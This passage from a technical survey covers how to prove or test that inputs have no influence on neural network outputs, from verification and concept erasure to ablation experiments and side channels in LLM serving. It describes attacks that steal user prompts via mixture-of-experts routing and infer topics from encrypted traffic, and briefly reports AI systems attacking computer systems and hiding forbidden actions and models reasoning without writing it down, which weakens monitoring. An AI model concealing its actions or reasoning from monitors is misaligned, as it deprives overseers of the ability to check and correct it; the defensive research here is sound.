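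Checking this directly for one census dataset would mean training 32,562 networks. The tool Sphynx trains about 7% of them and predicts a range for each weight. For example, if a weight is 1, 2 and 3 in three of the networks, its range must include at least [1, 3]. Sphynx widens the ranges to allow for the networks it did not train, and a solver then checks all networks within those ranges at once.

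For a network with two layers of 50 neurons, this reduced training time from 45 hours to about 3 and reduced the check for one set of inputs from 2.7 hours to 0.35 seconds. Across all the tests, Sphynx was right 93% of the time. In 1.1% of cases, it wrongly reported that the property held.

Those errors are possible because the ranges are statistical predictions. Under the method's assumptions, they contain any particular untrained network with probability at least 90%, so many of the 30,000 networks could fall outside them. The solver's proof is sound for the ranges but does not establish the property for the actual networks.

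In a later system, LUCID, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, avoid this gap by training every network. They define a network's confidence in a label as its score minus the highest other score. For each label c, LUCID computes an upper bound on

β_c = the highest confidence N has in c on any input that some N₋ᵢ labels differently.

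If N's confidence in c is above β_c, removing any one record leaves the label unchanged. The proof covers every possible input, not just a neighbourhood. LUCID keeps the problem manageable by first grouping all the networks into one set of weight ranges, then splitting the group where the bound is too loose.

Suppose β_c is 0.05. Scores of 0.60 and 0.40 give a confidence of 0.20, so LUCID returns the label unchanged. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 give a confidence of 0.04, so it picks the label at random, with probabilities that depend on ε. At ε = 0, the scores have no effect and every label is equally likely.

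On four datasets, the strictest setting reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 12.7 points for methods that add noise during training. The largest networks had two layers of 100 neurons, and computing a bound took up to 6.5 hours.

The comparison favours LUCID because its guarantee, *individual* differential privacy, is weaker. It protects only the people in one given dataset, whereas ordinary differential privacy holds for every dataset. Noise fitted to one dataset can itself reveal something about it. LUCID's guarantee also doesn't cover removing two people at once, since its analysis doesn't include the networks trained without both.

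### Concepts erased from activations

Sometimes the source is a concept, such as gender, that has no input or neuron of its own. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, edit a layer's activations so that no linear predictor can use them to predict the concept better than a constant guess. Let X be the activation vector and Z the concept. They prove that this holds exactly when

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every value z,

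or in other words, when every group has the same average activation. An equivalent condition is that X and Z have zero covariance.

One direction of the proof is short. For a linear predictor and a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, replacing each example's activations with its group's average cannot raise the expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor receives the same vector for every example, so it can do no better than a constant prediction.

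Among linear edits, with a constant shift allowed, LEACE makes the smallest average change that meets the condition:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction.

The next nonlinear layer can still recover the concept. Suppose that, after the edit, one activation is always 0 for group B. For group A, it is −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, so both groups average 0. Two neurons can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, which is 0 for B and at least 1 for A, so the layer can identify the group perfectly.

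Even for linear predictors, the guarantee covers only convex losses. In this example, the rule "group A if x is below −0.5" is right 87.5% of the time if the groups are equally large. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks pairs made up of one person from each group. Here, the person from A has the lower score in 75% of those pairs.

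Researchers erased gender from representations of short biographies produced by BERT, an early language model. A classifier that predicted professions lost 2 points of accuracy, and the gap between men and women in how often it identified the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they retrained the classifier on the edited data, the gap rose to 0.158. Part of the reason may be that the representations of men and women can have equal averages overall and still differ within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* imposes a separate condition within each class of the task.

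Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer of language models to erase information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. This raised LLaMA-7B's average prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect. The model evidently relies on this information, but the experiment doesn't show that the edited model no longer uses it at all.

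Newer distributional erasure methods aim to make the edited activations fully independent of the concept. If they succeeded exactly, no later layer, however nonlinear, could recover the concept from those activations. But equal distributions over thousands of dimensions are much harder to guarantee than equal averages. Earlier nonlinear methods based on one family of functions, or kernel, did not generalise well to others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear predictor while preserving the other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

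### Accuracy proofs that use an explanation

Interpretability researchers often explain most of a model's behaviour and treat the rest as noise. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turns such an explanation into a proof of a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The proof treats the unexplained part as taking its worst possible value, so it needs a bound on how much that part could reduce accuracy.

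Researchers trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no feed-forward layers. The head copies the number it attends to, and it attends far more to larger numbers. The attention weight grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1 in the number.

Running a model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the structure of attention to show that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs approximate the matrix that sets the attention scores with its strongest pattern and bound the resulting error.

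| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Shorter proof with no approximation of the attention matrix | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| With the attention matrix approximated | 67.5% | 2²² |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 points lower. Reducing the computation further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more, because the proof must assume that several small effects are all as harmful as possible at once. For example, setting the effect of word order on attention to zero barely changed the models' accuracy, but a proof can't ignore that effect and has to allow for the most damaging order.

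The attention matrix is a product of four matrices. Approximating the product leaves a small error. But when the team approximated each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

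Later work shows the same problem in larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. If the description is off by at most εₗ₋₁ before layer l, then after it the error is at most

εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l),

where Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If every Kₗ were 3, ten layers would multiply the initial error by about 59,000. On a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single feed-forward layer but vacuous for the whole model.

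*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) avoids this growth by checking each layer of GPT-2 separately. It uses a verifier to bound the difference between a layer's activations and their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations with a few active features. The bound covers a continuous region around the activations produced when synonyms replace words in a sentence. At layer 1, the bound was typically below 1 for every entry of the difference vector. The bounds were larger at later layers. Looseness was not the only cause, because attacks also found larger real errors there.

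Training one autoencoder to be easier to verify reduced its bound by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when words were replaced with synonyms. The model's own sensitivity to synonyms may partly explain this, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

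## Intervention experiments and what they can establish

Proofs about GPT-2 still cover only single layers or very small changes to the input, and current models are far larger. When interpretability researchers say that a component of such a model doesn't matter, they usually rely on an experiment. They replace the component's activation with another value, run the rest of the model as usual, and see whether the output changes.

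An *ablation* replaces a component's activation with a value that should carry no information about the current text. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many texts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another text chosen at random. In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other text deliberately. For example, they might copy a head's activation from a sentence about Italy into a run on a sentence about France.

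If replacing a component's value changes the output even once, the component can influence the output, and any noninterference claim that covers that replacement is false. Such a claim remains unproved even if a million replacements leave the output unchanged, because another input text or replacement value might still change it.

Testing can put a statistical limit on how often the output would change. If a million randomly drawn texts show no change, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 texts in a million would show one. A service that handles a billion similar texts a day could still have up to about 3,000 changes daily. The limit doesn't apply to texts that an attacker chooses.

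Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a more detailed explanation. Suppose the explanation is that a head responds only to whether a quotation is open. The researcher replaces the head's activation with one from an otherwise random text that matches on this point, and does the same for every other part of the explanation. If the model performs much worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it performs equally well on average, the explanation may still be wrong, because improvements on some texts can offset errors on others.

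### Systems that nobody can reset

A researcher who has a model's weights can run it twice from the same state, so a single changed output is conclusive evidence of influence. Someone studying a commercial service can't do this, because the service's state changes between requests and other people's activity affects it. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) addresses this second case, including questions such as whether Google uses information about a visitor to choose advertisements.

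Interference is provably the same thing as a causal effect. In Judea Pearl's standard account, X has an effect on Y if setting X to two different values, with certain other variables fixed, gives Y two different probability distributions. A system violates probabilistic noninterference exactly when its secret inputs have such an effect on its public outputs for some fixed sequence of public inputs.

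Two more theorems show that any method an outside observer uses to report interference or noninterference can be wrong, even if the system is deterministic and the observer sees all its inputs and outputs. A report of interference can be wrong because the observed responses could have come from a system that gives the same series whatever anyone sends it, and such a system satisfies noninterference. The observer can also be wrong in reporting noninterference, because the system might have responded differently to some other secret input.

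Random assignment can still provide strong evidence of interference. Tschantz and colleagues explain this with a drug trial on mice. Suppose a scientist gives the drug to 10 of 20 mice, chosen at random, and exactly those 10 die. The drug might be harmless if the mice that got it happened to be the ones that were going to die anyway. But there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 mice from 20, so the chance of that coincidence is about 1 in 185,000.

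In an experiment on a web service, fresh visitor profiles can serve as the subjects, as mice do in a lab experiment. In one study the team discusses, Latanya Sweeney found that searches for characteristically Black names produced more advertisements with the word "arrested" than searches for characteristically white names. Such an experiment tests Google and its advertisers as one system, so it can't show whether the influence passes through an advertiser. The method can detect interference but not noninterference, which the team left to future work.

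### Information without influence, and influence without information

Researchers cannot always replace interventions with a search for components that hold information about the source. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) gives two counterexamples.

In the first, a neuron's activation is strongly correlated with a protected attribute, such as sex, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The neuron is therefore causally disconnected, like the unit h₁ described earlier, and removing it does not change the network's output.

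In the second example, a neuron carries no information about a variable M but controls whether M affects the output. Let M be 0 or 1, let W be 0 or −2 independently of M, and let the output be ReLU(M + W). The output equals M when W is 0, but is always 0 when W is −2. Removing W's neuron makes the output equal M every time. If both values of each variable are equally likely, this raises the output's information about M from 0.31 bits to 1 bit.

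The team then tested how often information predicts influence in practice. Their measure of information flow accounts for neurons that are informative only together. For example, if one neuron holds a random bit and another holds the exclusive-or of that bit with M, they reveal M only in combination. The measure for each neuron is the most information about M that it adds to what any group of neurons in the same layer provides. Multiplying this by the size of each outgoing weight gives a figure for that connection.

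They mostly estimated the information by training classifiers to guess the attribute from the activations. If the attribute is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a classifier that is right 75% of the time proves that the activations hold at least 0.19 bits of information about it. A classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a better one might succeed. On their artificial dataset, for example, a linear classifier did very poorly and they needed a nonlinear one.

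They trained 100 networks for each setting and cut one connection at a time. In the table, −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which cutting connections with more flow about the protected attribute reduced bias more, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Networks | Hidden neurons | First layer tested | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 3 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Census data | 3 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
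| Census data, more inputs | 6 | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Digit images | 30 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that information flow can suggest where to intervene, which seems fair for the small networks. On the artificial data, gradually weakening connections chosen this way reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2. But even the best correlation in the table accounts for less than 40% of the variation, and the relationship nearly disappeared in the digit networks, perhaps because cutting one connection in a larger network has little effect. The measure can help researchers choose experiments, but a low value is not a reason to skip one.

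### Later components compensate

On the artificial data, cutting the connections most important for accuracy at first left accuracy steady while bias rose. The team suspected that other connections had taken over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found compensation in language models. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop backups.

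In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when an individual attention head is removed, using ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

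In one experiment, researchers resample-ablated each head of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on a million tokens. For many heads, the score fell by less than the head's direct effect because the rest of the model compensated. This compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. An average change near zero can therefore result from substantial changes in both directions.

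Normalisation causes part of the compensation, possibly 30%. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, of which a head contributes 0.5. Removing the head shortens the residual stream's vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number. If this raises every score by 2%, the new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 rather than 0.5. This happens even if no later neuron or head reacts. Another part of the compensation comes from a small set of neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. The set varies with the prompt.

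If compensation were exact for every text and every replacement value, the head would have no influence on the output, just as s has none in the running example. Rushing and Nanda observed much less exact compensation. The practical danger is that, as with max(a, b), a head whose removal changes little may be essential once its backup is gone. Finding the backup requires testing groups of components.

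There are too many groups of heads to test them all. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how language models recover from corrupted text, ablates random groups of heads in layers of eight heads. For groups of four, it tries 3 of the 70 possible groups in each layer. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form about 17 million possible groups of four.

Its ablation also leaves part of each head working. The ablated head attends equally to every position available to it, so it still passes on an average of the information from those positions. An unchanged output would show only that the model doesn't need the head to attend to some positions more than others.

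### Replacement values that never occur naturally

Suppose a component's activation h is always −1 or 1, equally often, and the next layer uses two ReLUs to compute |h|. The output is always 1, so resample ablation never changes it. Mean ablation sets h to 0, a value the model never produces, and the output falls to 0. The resample ablation result is consistent with the claim that h has no influence over the values it normally takes, but the mean ablation result disproves the broader claim that no value of h can change the output.

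The choice of replacement also matters in real models. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. LayerNorm amplified the remaining scores on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been contributing to it.

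Patching a direction can produce a more misleading result. Recall the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, in which the hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction with equal parts of h₁ and h₂ carries x to the output, and patches it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

- Before the patch, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.
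- The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in this run and 5 in the other. To match it, the patch adds 2 to each of the two units.
- The units are now (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the other run returns.

The patch uses a difference in h₁, which does not affect the model's output, to activate the dormant pathway through h₂. The result therefore does not prove that the model uses the direction, though it appears to. Makelov and colleagues found similar misleading effects in real language models, including on a factual recall task.

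Copying both h₁ and h₂ in full from the other run exposes the error, because it gives (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. For noninterference, the patched result refutes the claim that the direction cannot affect the output, but not a claim limited to activations that the model can produce, because no input gives (3, 2, 1).

### Influence on rare inputs

A component that matters only for unusual text will often seem irrelevant in a test on ordinary text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter language model. On each run, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But which activations are weakest depends on the text, so this doesn't mean the model could permanently lose 92% of its neurons.

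One study found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are in the highest or lowest 3% of their usual values. An ablation test on a few random texts may therefore include hardly any of the cases in which a given neuron has the most influence.

Even a very large sample of text can miss a neuron's strongest activations. One team used AI agents to describe in words what makes each neuron fire, and could then write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A test on the entire collection would not have shown what those neurons do at these higher activations.

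### Experiments on large models

Experiments can nevertheless find influences in models that no verifier can handle. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The questions hadn't changed, so the statement clearly influenced the answers.

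The effect was traced to attention. Features that detect harm interact with a feature related to refusal, and this reduces the model's attention to the correct answer. Pushing the activations away from that single feature restored accuracy to 93%. So the feature can influence the answer, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it is the only route. The write-up describes the results as preliminary.

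Researchers use similar experiments to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its final answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. This makes it riskier to assume that the written reasoning contains everything that led to the answer. But being able to solve a problem without written reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning has no influence when the model does write it, just as having a working backup doesn't prove that an attention head is unused.

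The great advantage of these experiments is that each test needs little more than another run of the model, on any text the researcher considers realistic. The experiments can also use the same software and rounding as the deployed model, which avoids the gap between exact arithmetic and real hardware that affects many proofs. They can also reduce the work left for a verifier, as the random inputs did in the ACAS Xu study by Gokulanathan and colleagues.

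### Anthropic's move away from complete explanations

A complete explanation of a model's mechanisms would be a natural starting point for proving that part of the model has no influence on its output. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for such an explanation by breaking models into understandable components and describing how those components interact. In December 2026, Lindsey explained why the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of detail.

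One reason is that complete accounts have proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these methods, although the monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The need has also become more urgent. Written reasoning may reveal less as models improve, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

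Finding that changing one feature stops a bad action is useful, even if the rest of the model remains unexplained. Showing that a feature played no part in the action would require much more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too early, partly because the last layer of an influential early image model was unusually confusing. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

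Even if neurons in the largest language models can be understood, that is not yet enough for a proof, which would have to bound the effect of everything the neurons' descriptions miss. When Tigges and colleagues replaced strongly active neurons with simulations based on their written descriptions, the simulations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neurons.

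## Influence found in deployed systems through batching, timing and caches

A proof about a network's mathematical function covers only the numbers the function returns. A service that runs the network also determines which requests it processes together, in what order it adds numbers, what it keeps in memory and when it sends each piece of an answer. Each of these can let one user's data affect what another person sees.

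### Experts with limited room

In a standard transformer, one user's input does not affect the results of other users in the same batch, in exact arithmetic. In some mixture-of-experts models, it can. A gate sends each token to a few experts, and many implementations limit how many tokens from a batch each expert processes. Once an expert reaches its limit, further tokens skip it and continue along the residual connection.

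Suppose two users each send two tokens, each expert can process two tokens, and the router ranks expert 1 highest for all four. If the layer assigns tokens in batch order, user 1's tokens fill expert 1. If user 1 had written text that the router sent to expert 2, expert 1 would have processed user 2's tokens. User 2's output therefore depends on user 1's text.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed this dependence on other requests in the open model Mixtral-8x7B. By default, Mixtral doesn't limit how many tokens each expert processes and is unaffected, so they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96 tokens. Their test prompt asked for 1 + 1, and the model's most likely next token was "2". With certain text in the other seven requests, one of the prompt's tokens exceeded an expert's limit and "1" became the most likely answer.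 They found no such error once each expert had room for half the batch, but only removing the limit rules out the dependence.

The same competition for places can reveal what someone else wrote. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied a design in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. Whether my token gets a place then depends on your tokens' scores, so my output carries information about your text. Using the first two blocks of Mixtral, modified to route tokens this way, they recovered 996 of 1,000 secret English words.

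The conditions strongly favoured the attack, though. The team had the model's weights, controlled which requests shared a batch and in what order, and could resubmit the secret as often as they liked. They had also rounded the gate's weights to make ties more common. The experiment proves that the leak exists but gives little evidence of how easily anyone could exploit it in a commercial service.

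The label checker that Küchler and colleagues built rejected dynamic quantisation. A similar checker should also reject both designs, because the choice of tokens in each depends on several users.

### Rounding that depends on the load

Some influence between users doesn't appear in the computation graph, because it comes from rounding, which depends on the order of additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1,000. If one core adds the first two numbers while another adds the last two, the partial sums are 1,000 and 8, and their total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

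How a GPU kernel divides a sum often depends on the batch size. In a large batch, each core can compute one user's whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so several cores share each sum. The number of other requests therefore affects how the machine rounds each user's results.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect on the language model Qwen3-235B. The team sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

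As with the lender's threshold, a difference in the last few digits has no visible effect unless two tokens have nearly equal scores. Then it can change which word the model chooses, and the model generates every later word from different text.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that running a language model on exactly the same batch normally gives exactly the same result. The server is a deterministic function of all the requests together, but it looks random to a user who can see only one of them. This counts against an explanation that had been common, that the apparent randomness comes from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

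Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding each user's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an attention kernel can always split a sum over 1,000 positions into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of blocks that keeps the GPU busiest. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these kernels instead of 26.

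### What serving systems offer in 2026

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, define batch invariance as a claim about pairs of runs. If x is a request, including its random seed, and B is the state of the rest of the batch, then

F(x; B) = F(x; B′) for every B and B′.

This is noninterference with B as the source. The serving framework SGLang violates it under its standard settings. When the team changed only the load on the server, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model gave different text on 790 of 1,319 school mathematics problems and a different final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed at about 94%, so an accuracy test would have missed these changes.

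SGLang and vLLM both have optional batch-invariant modes. When SGLang's came out, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described its mode as a beta feature and listed many tested models, along with an exception for some tensor sizes when a model runs across several GPUs. Outside tests are worthwhile, since in Yang, In and Zhang's *Batch-invariance* (2025) none of the small models tested on vLLM's first version was batch-invariant, although the tests did not include the model for which the developers had claimed success.

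These modes use one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the faster kernels and fixes the values that the server uses to choose between them. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the program that makes this choice has 8,076 intermediate values, and fixing three of them blocks every path from the batch to the choice of kernel. This is information-flow analysis applied to the server's code, and Xin and colleagues cite Denning for the policy.

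Median latency with Detent was about 10% higher than with ordinary serving. The existing modes took 2.4 to 5.7 times as long as Detent on average, partly because they could not keep up at the highest loads. *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of 5% to 7% from another approach, keeping the batch shape fixed.

Detent's proof covers only the choice of kernels. It assumes that each kernel is batch-invariant, which the team tested but did not prove, and that each user's output mathematically depends only on that user's input. A checker of the computation graph could complement Detent by proving the second assumption.

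Protecting the values can create a new influence on timing. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how one request for a deterministic result forces the whole batch to use slower kernels, which cuts throughput by 56%. The other users' text stays the same or changes only through rounding, but it arrives later.

### Shared caches

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. Because of the causal mask, a model's internal results for this opening don't depend on what follows, so a server can store and reuse them. This technique, called prompt caching, makes the answer start sooner and, in exact arithmetic, doesn't change it. If users share the cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

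In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for random prompts with response times for prompts that began with text another account had just sent. Seven providers, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all users of at least one model. After the team informed them, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

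Gu and colleagues also inferred from the timing that one of OpenAI's text-embedding models had a causal mask, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Only a model with a causal mask can reuse an opening in this way.

A year later, Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found no sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks when customers contacted them directly. But many people use these companies through OpenRouter, a gateway that by default sends everyone's requests under its own account. The providers then treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one, and caches were shared again:

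| Provider | Evidence of sharing between OpenRouter customers |
|---|---|
| Groq | Its usage reports showed cached text in every test |
| Fireworks | Response times differed far more than chance could explain |
| OpenAI | Its usage reports showed cached text in 4.8% of tests |

The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report, but the paper mentions no fix.

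### Bursts and packet sizes

Timing can also reveal information about a user's prompt to someone who only watches network traffic. In speculative decoding, a quick method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives in larger bursts. One study, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, tried to use these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. At a temperature of 0.3, accuracy ranged from 78% to 100% across four versions of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing.

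Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length. If a service sends each token in its own packet, an observer can estimate the length of every token.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal a conversation's topic. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, in 100 different wordings, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of conversation by their encrypted traffic. For 17 models, they project that an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about that topic. They extrapolated this from a test set in which money-laundering conversations were much more common, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher.

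OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to each packet, and Mistral did something similar. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) lists xAI as having deployed a protection too. In a test on GPT-4o mini, the random text lowered a standard accuracy score for the classifier from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk practical. The protection is still far from noninterference, which would require a fixed number of packets, each of a fixed size and sent at a fixed time. That would use more bandwidth and make users wait.

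### Constant-time programs

Cryptographers have a formal way to handle timing. They add an execution trace to what the observer sees and prove noninterference for the combined output. The trace T usually lists every branch the program takes and every memory address it reads or writes. For a program with public output f, the requirement is

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) and T(x, s₁) = T(x, s₂) for every x, s₁ and s₂.

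A program that meets the condition on T is called constant-time, although its running time may still depend on the public input x. Take a ReLU whose input z and result y are both secret:

`if z > 0 then y := z else y := 0`

The type system of Volpano, Smith and Irvine accepts this program because it assigns only to a secret variable. But the trace shows the first branch for z = 2 and the second for z = −1, so the program is not constant-time. This version is:

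`m := (z > 0); y := m * z`

Here m is 1 or 0, and the program performs the same steps for every z. By contrast, `y := table[z]` fails even though it has no branch, because the address it reads depends on z. Including addresses also catches Agat's example of a leak through the processor's cache.

*Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) introduced ct-verif, a tool that checks this property with a form of self-composition. It runs two copies of the program in step and proves that they always take the same branches and access the same memory addresses. The team verified the underlying method in the proof assistant Coq and applied the tool to real cryptographic code.

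Researchers have mostly tested neural networks for timing leaks rather than proving that they have none. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) recovered both the parameters and the inputs of networks on microcontrollers from their timing and power use. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) compared 5,000 runs on one fixed input with 5,000 on random inputs and found that the running time of activation functions depended on the data. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) addresses this dependence. There seems to be no proof that a complete language-model server runs in constant time.

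Dense layers are probably easy to run in constant time, because they perform the same multiplications at the same addresses for every input. Steps that save work are harder. A word's number selects a row of the embedding table, a gate selects which experts' weights to read, and the answer's length determines how many times the model runs. A constant-time server would have to read every row and every expert's weights, and continue every answer to the maximum length.

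### Stating the assumptions

If a provider claims that "no customer can affect or observe another customer's requests", "customer" has to be defined, because one account may represent thousands of people, as in OpenRouter's case. "Observe" has to cover response times, packet sizes and the usage report, which in Groq's case revealed the cache without anyone measuring response times.

The claim also has to name the software and its settings. Adding a capacity limit to Mixtral lets one user's input affect another user's output, even though the weights stay the same. Switching to a different kernel can do the same without changing the weights or the computation graph. A proof for one configuration doesn't cover the next version of the server, and operators update servers often.

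A server can check some assumptions while it runs. Detent checks, for each new combination of inputs, that its conditions for choosing a kernel hold. If one fails, the engine stops with an error instead of falling back on another kernel, which protects the guarantee but interrupts the service. The providers in Fahey's tests had no comparable check on who controlled an account.
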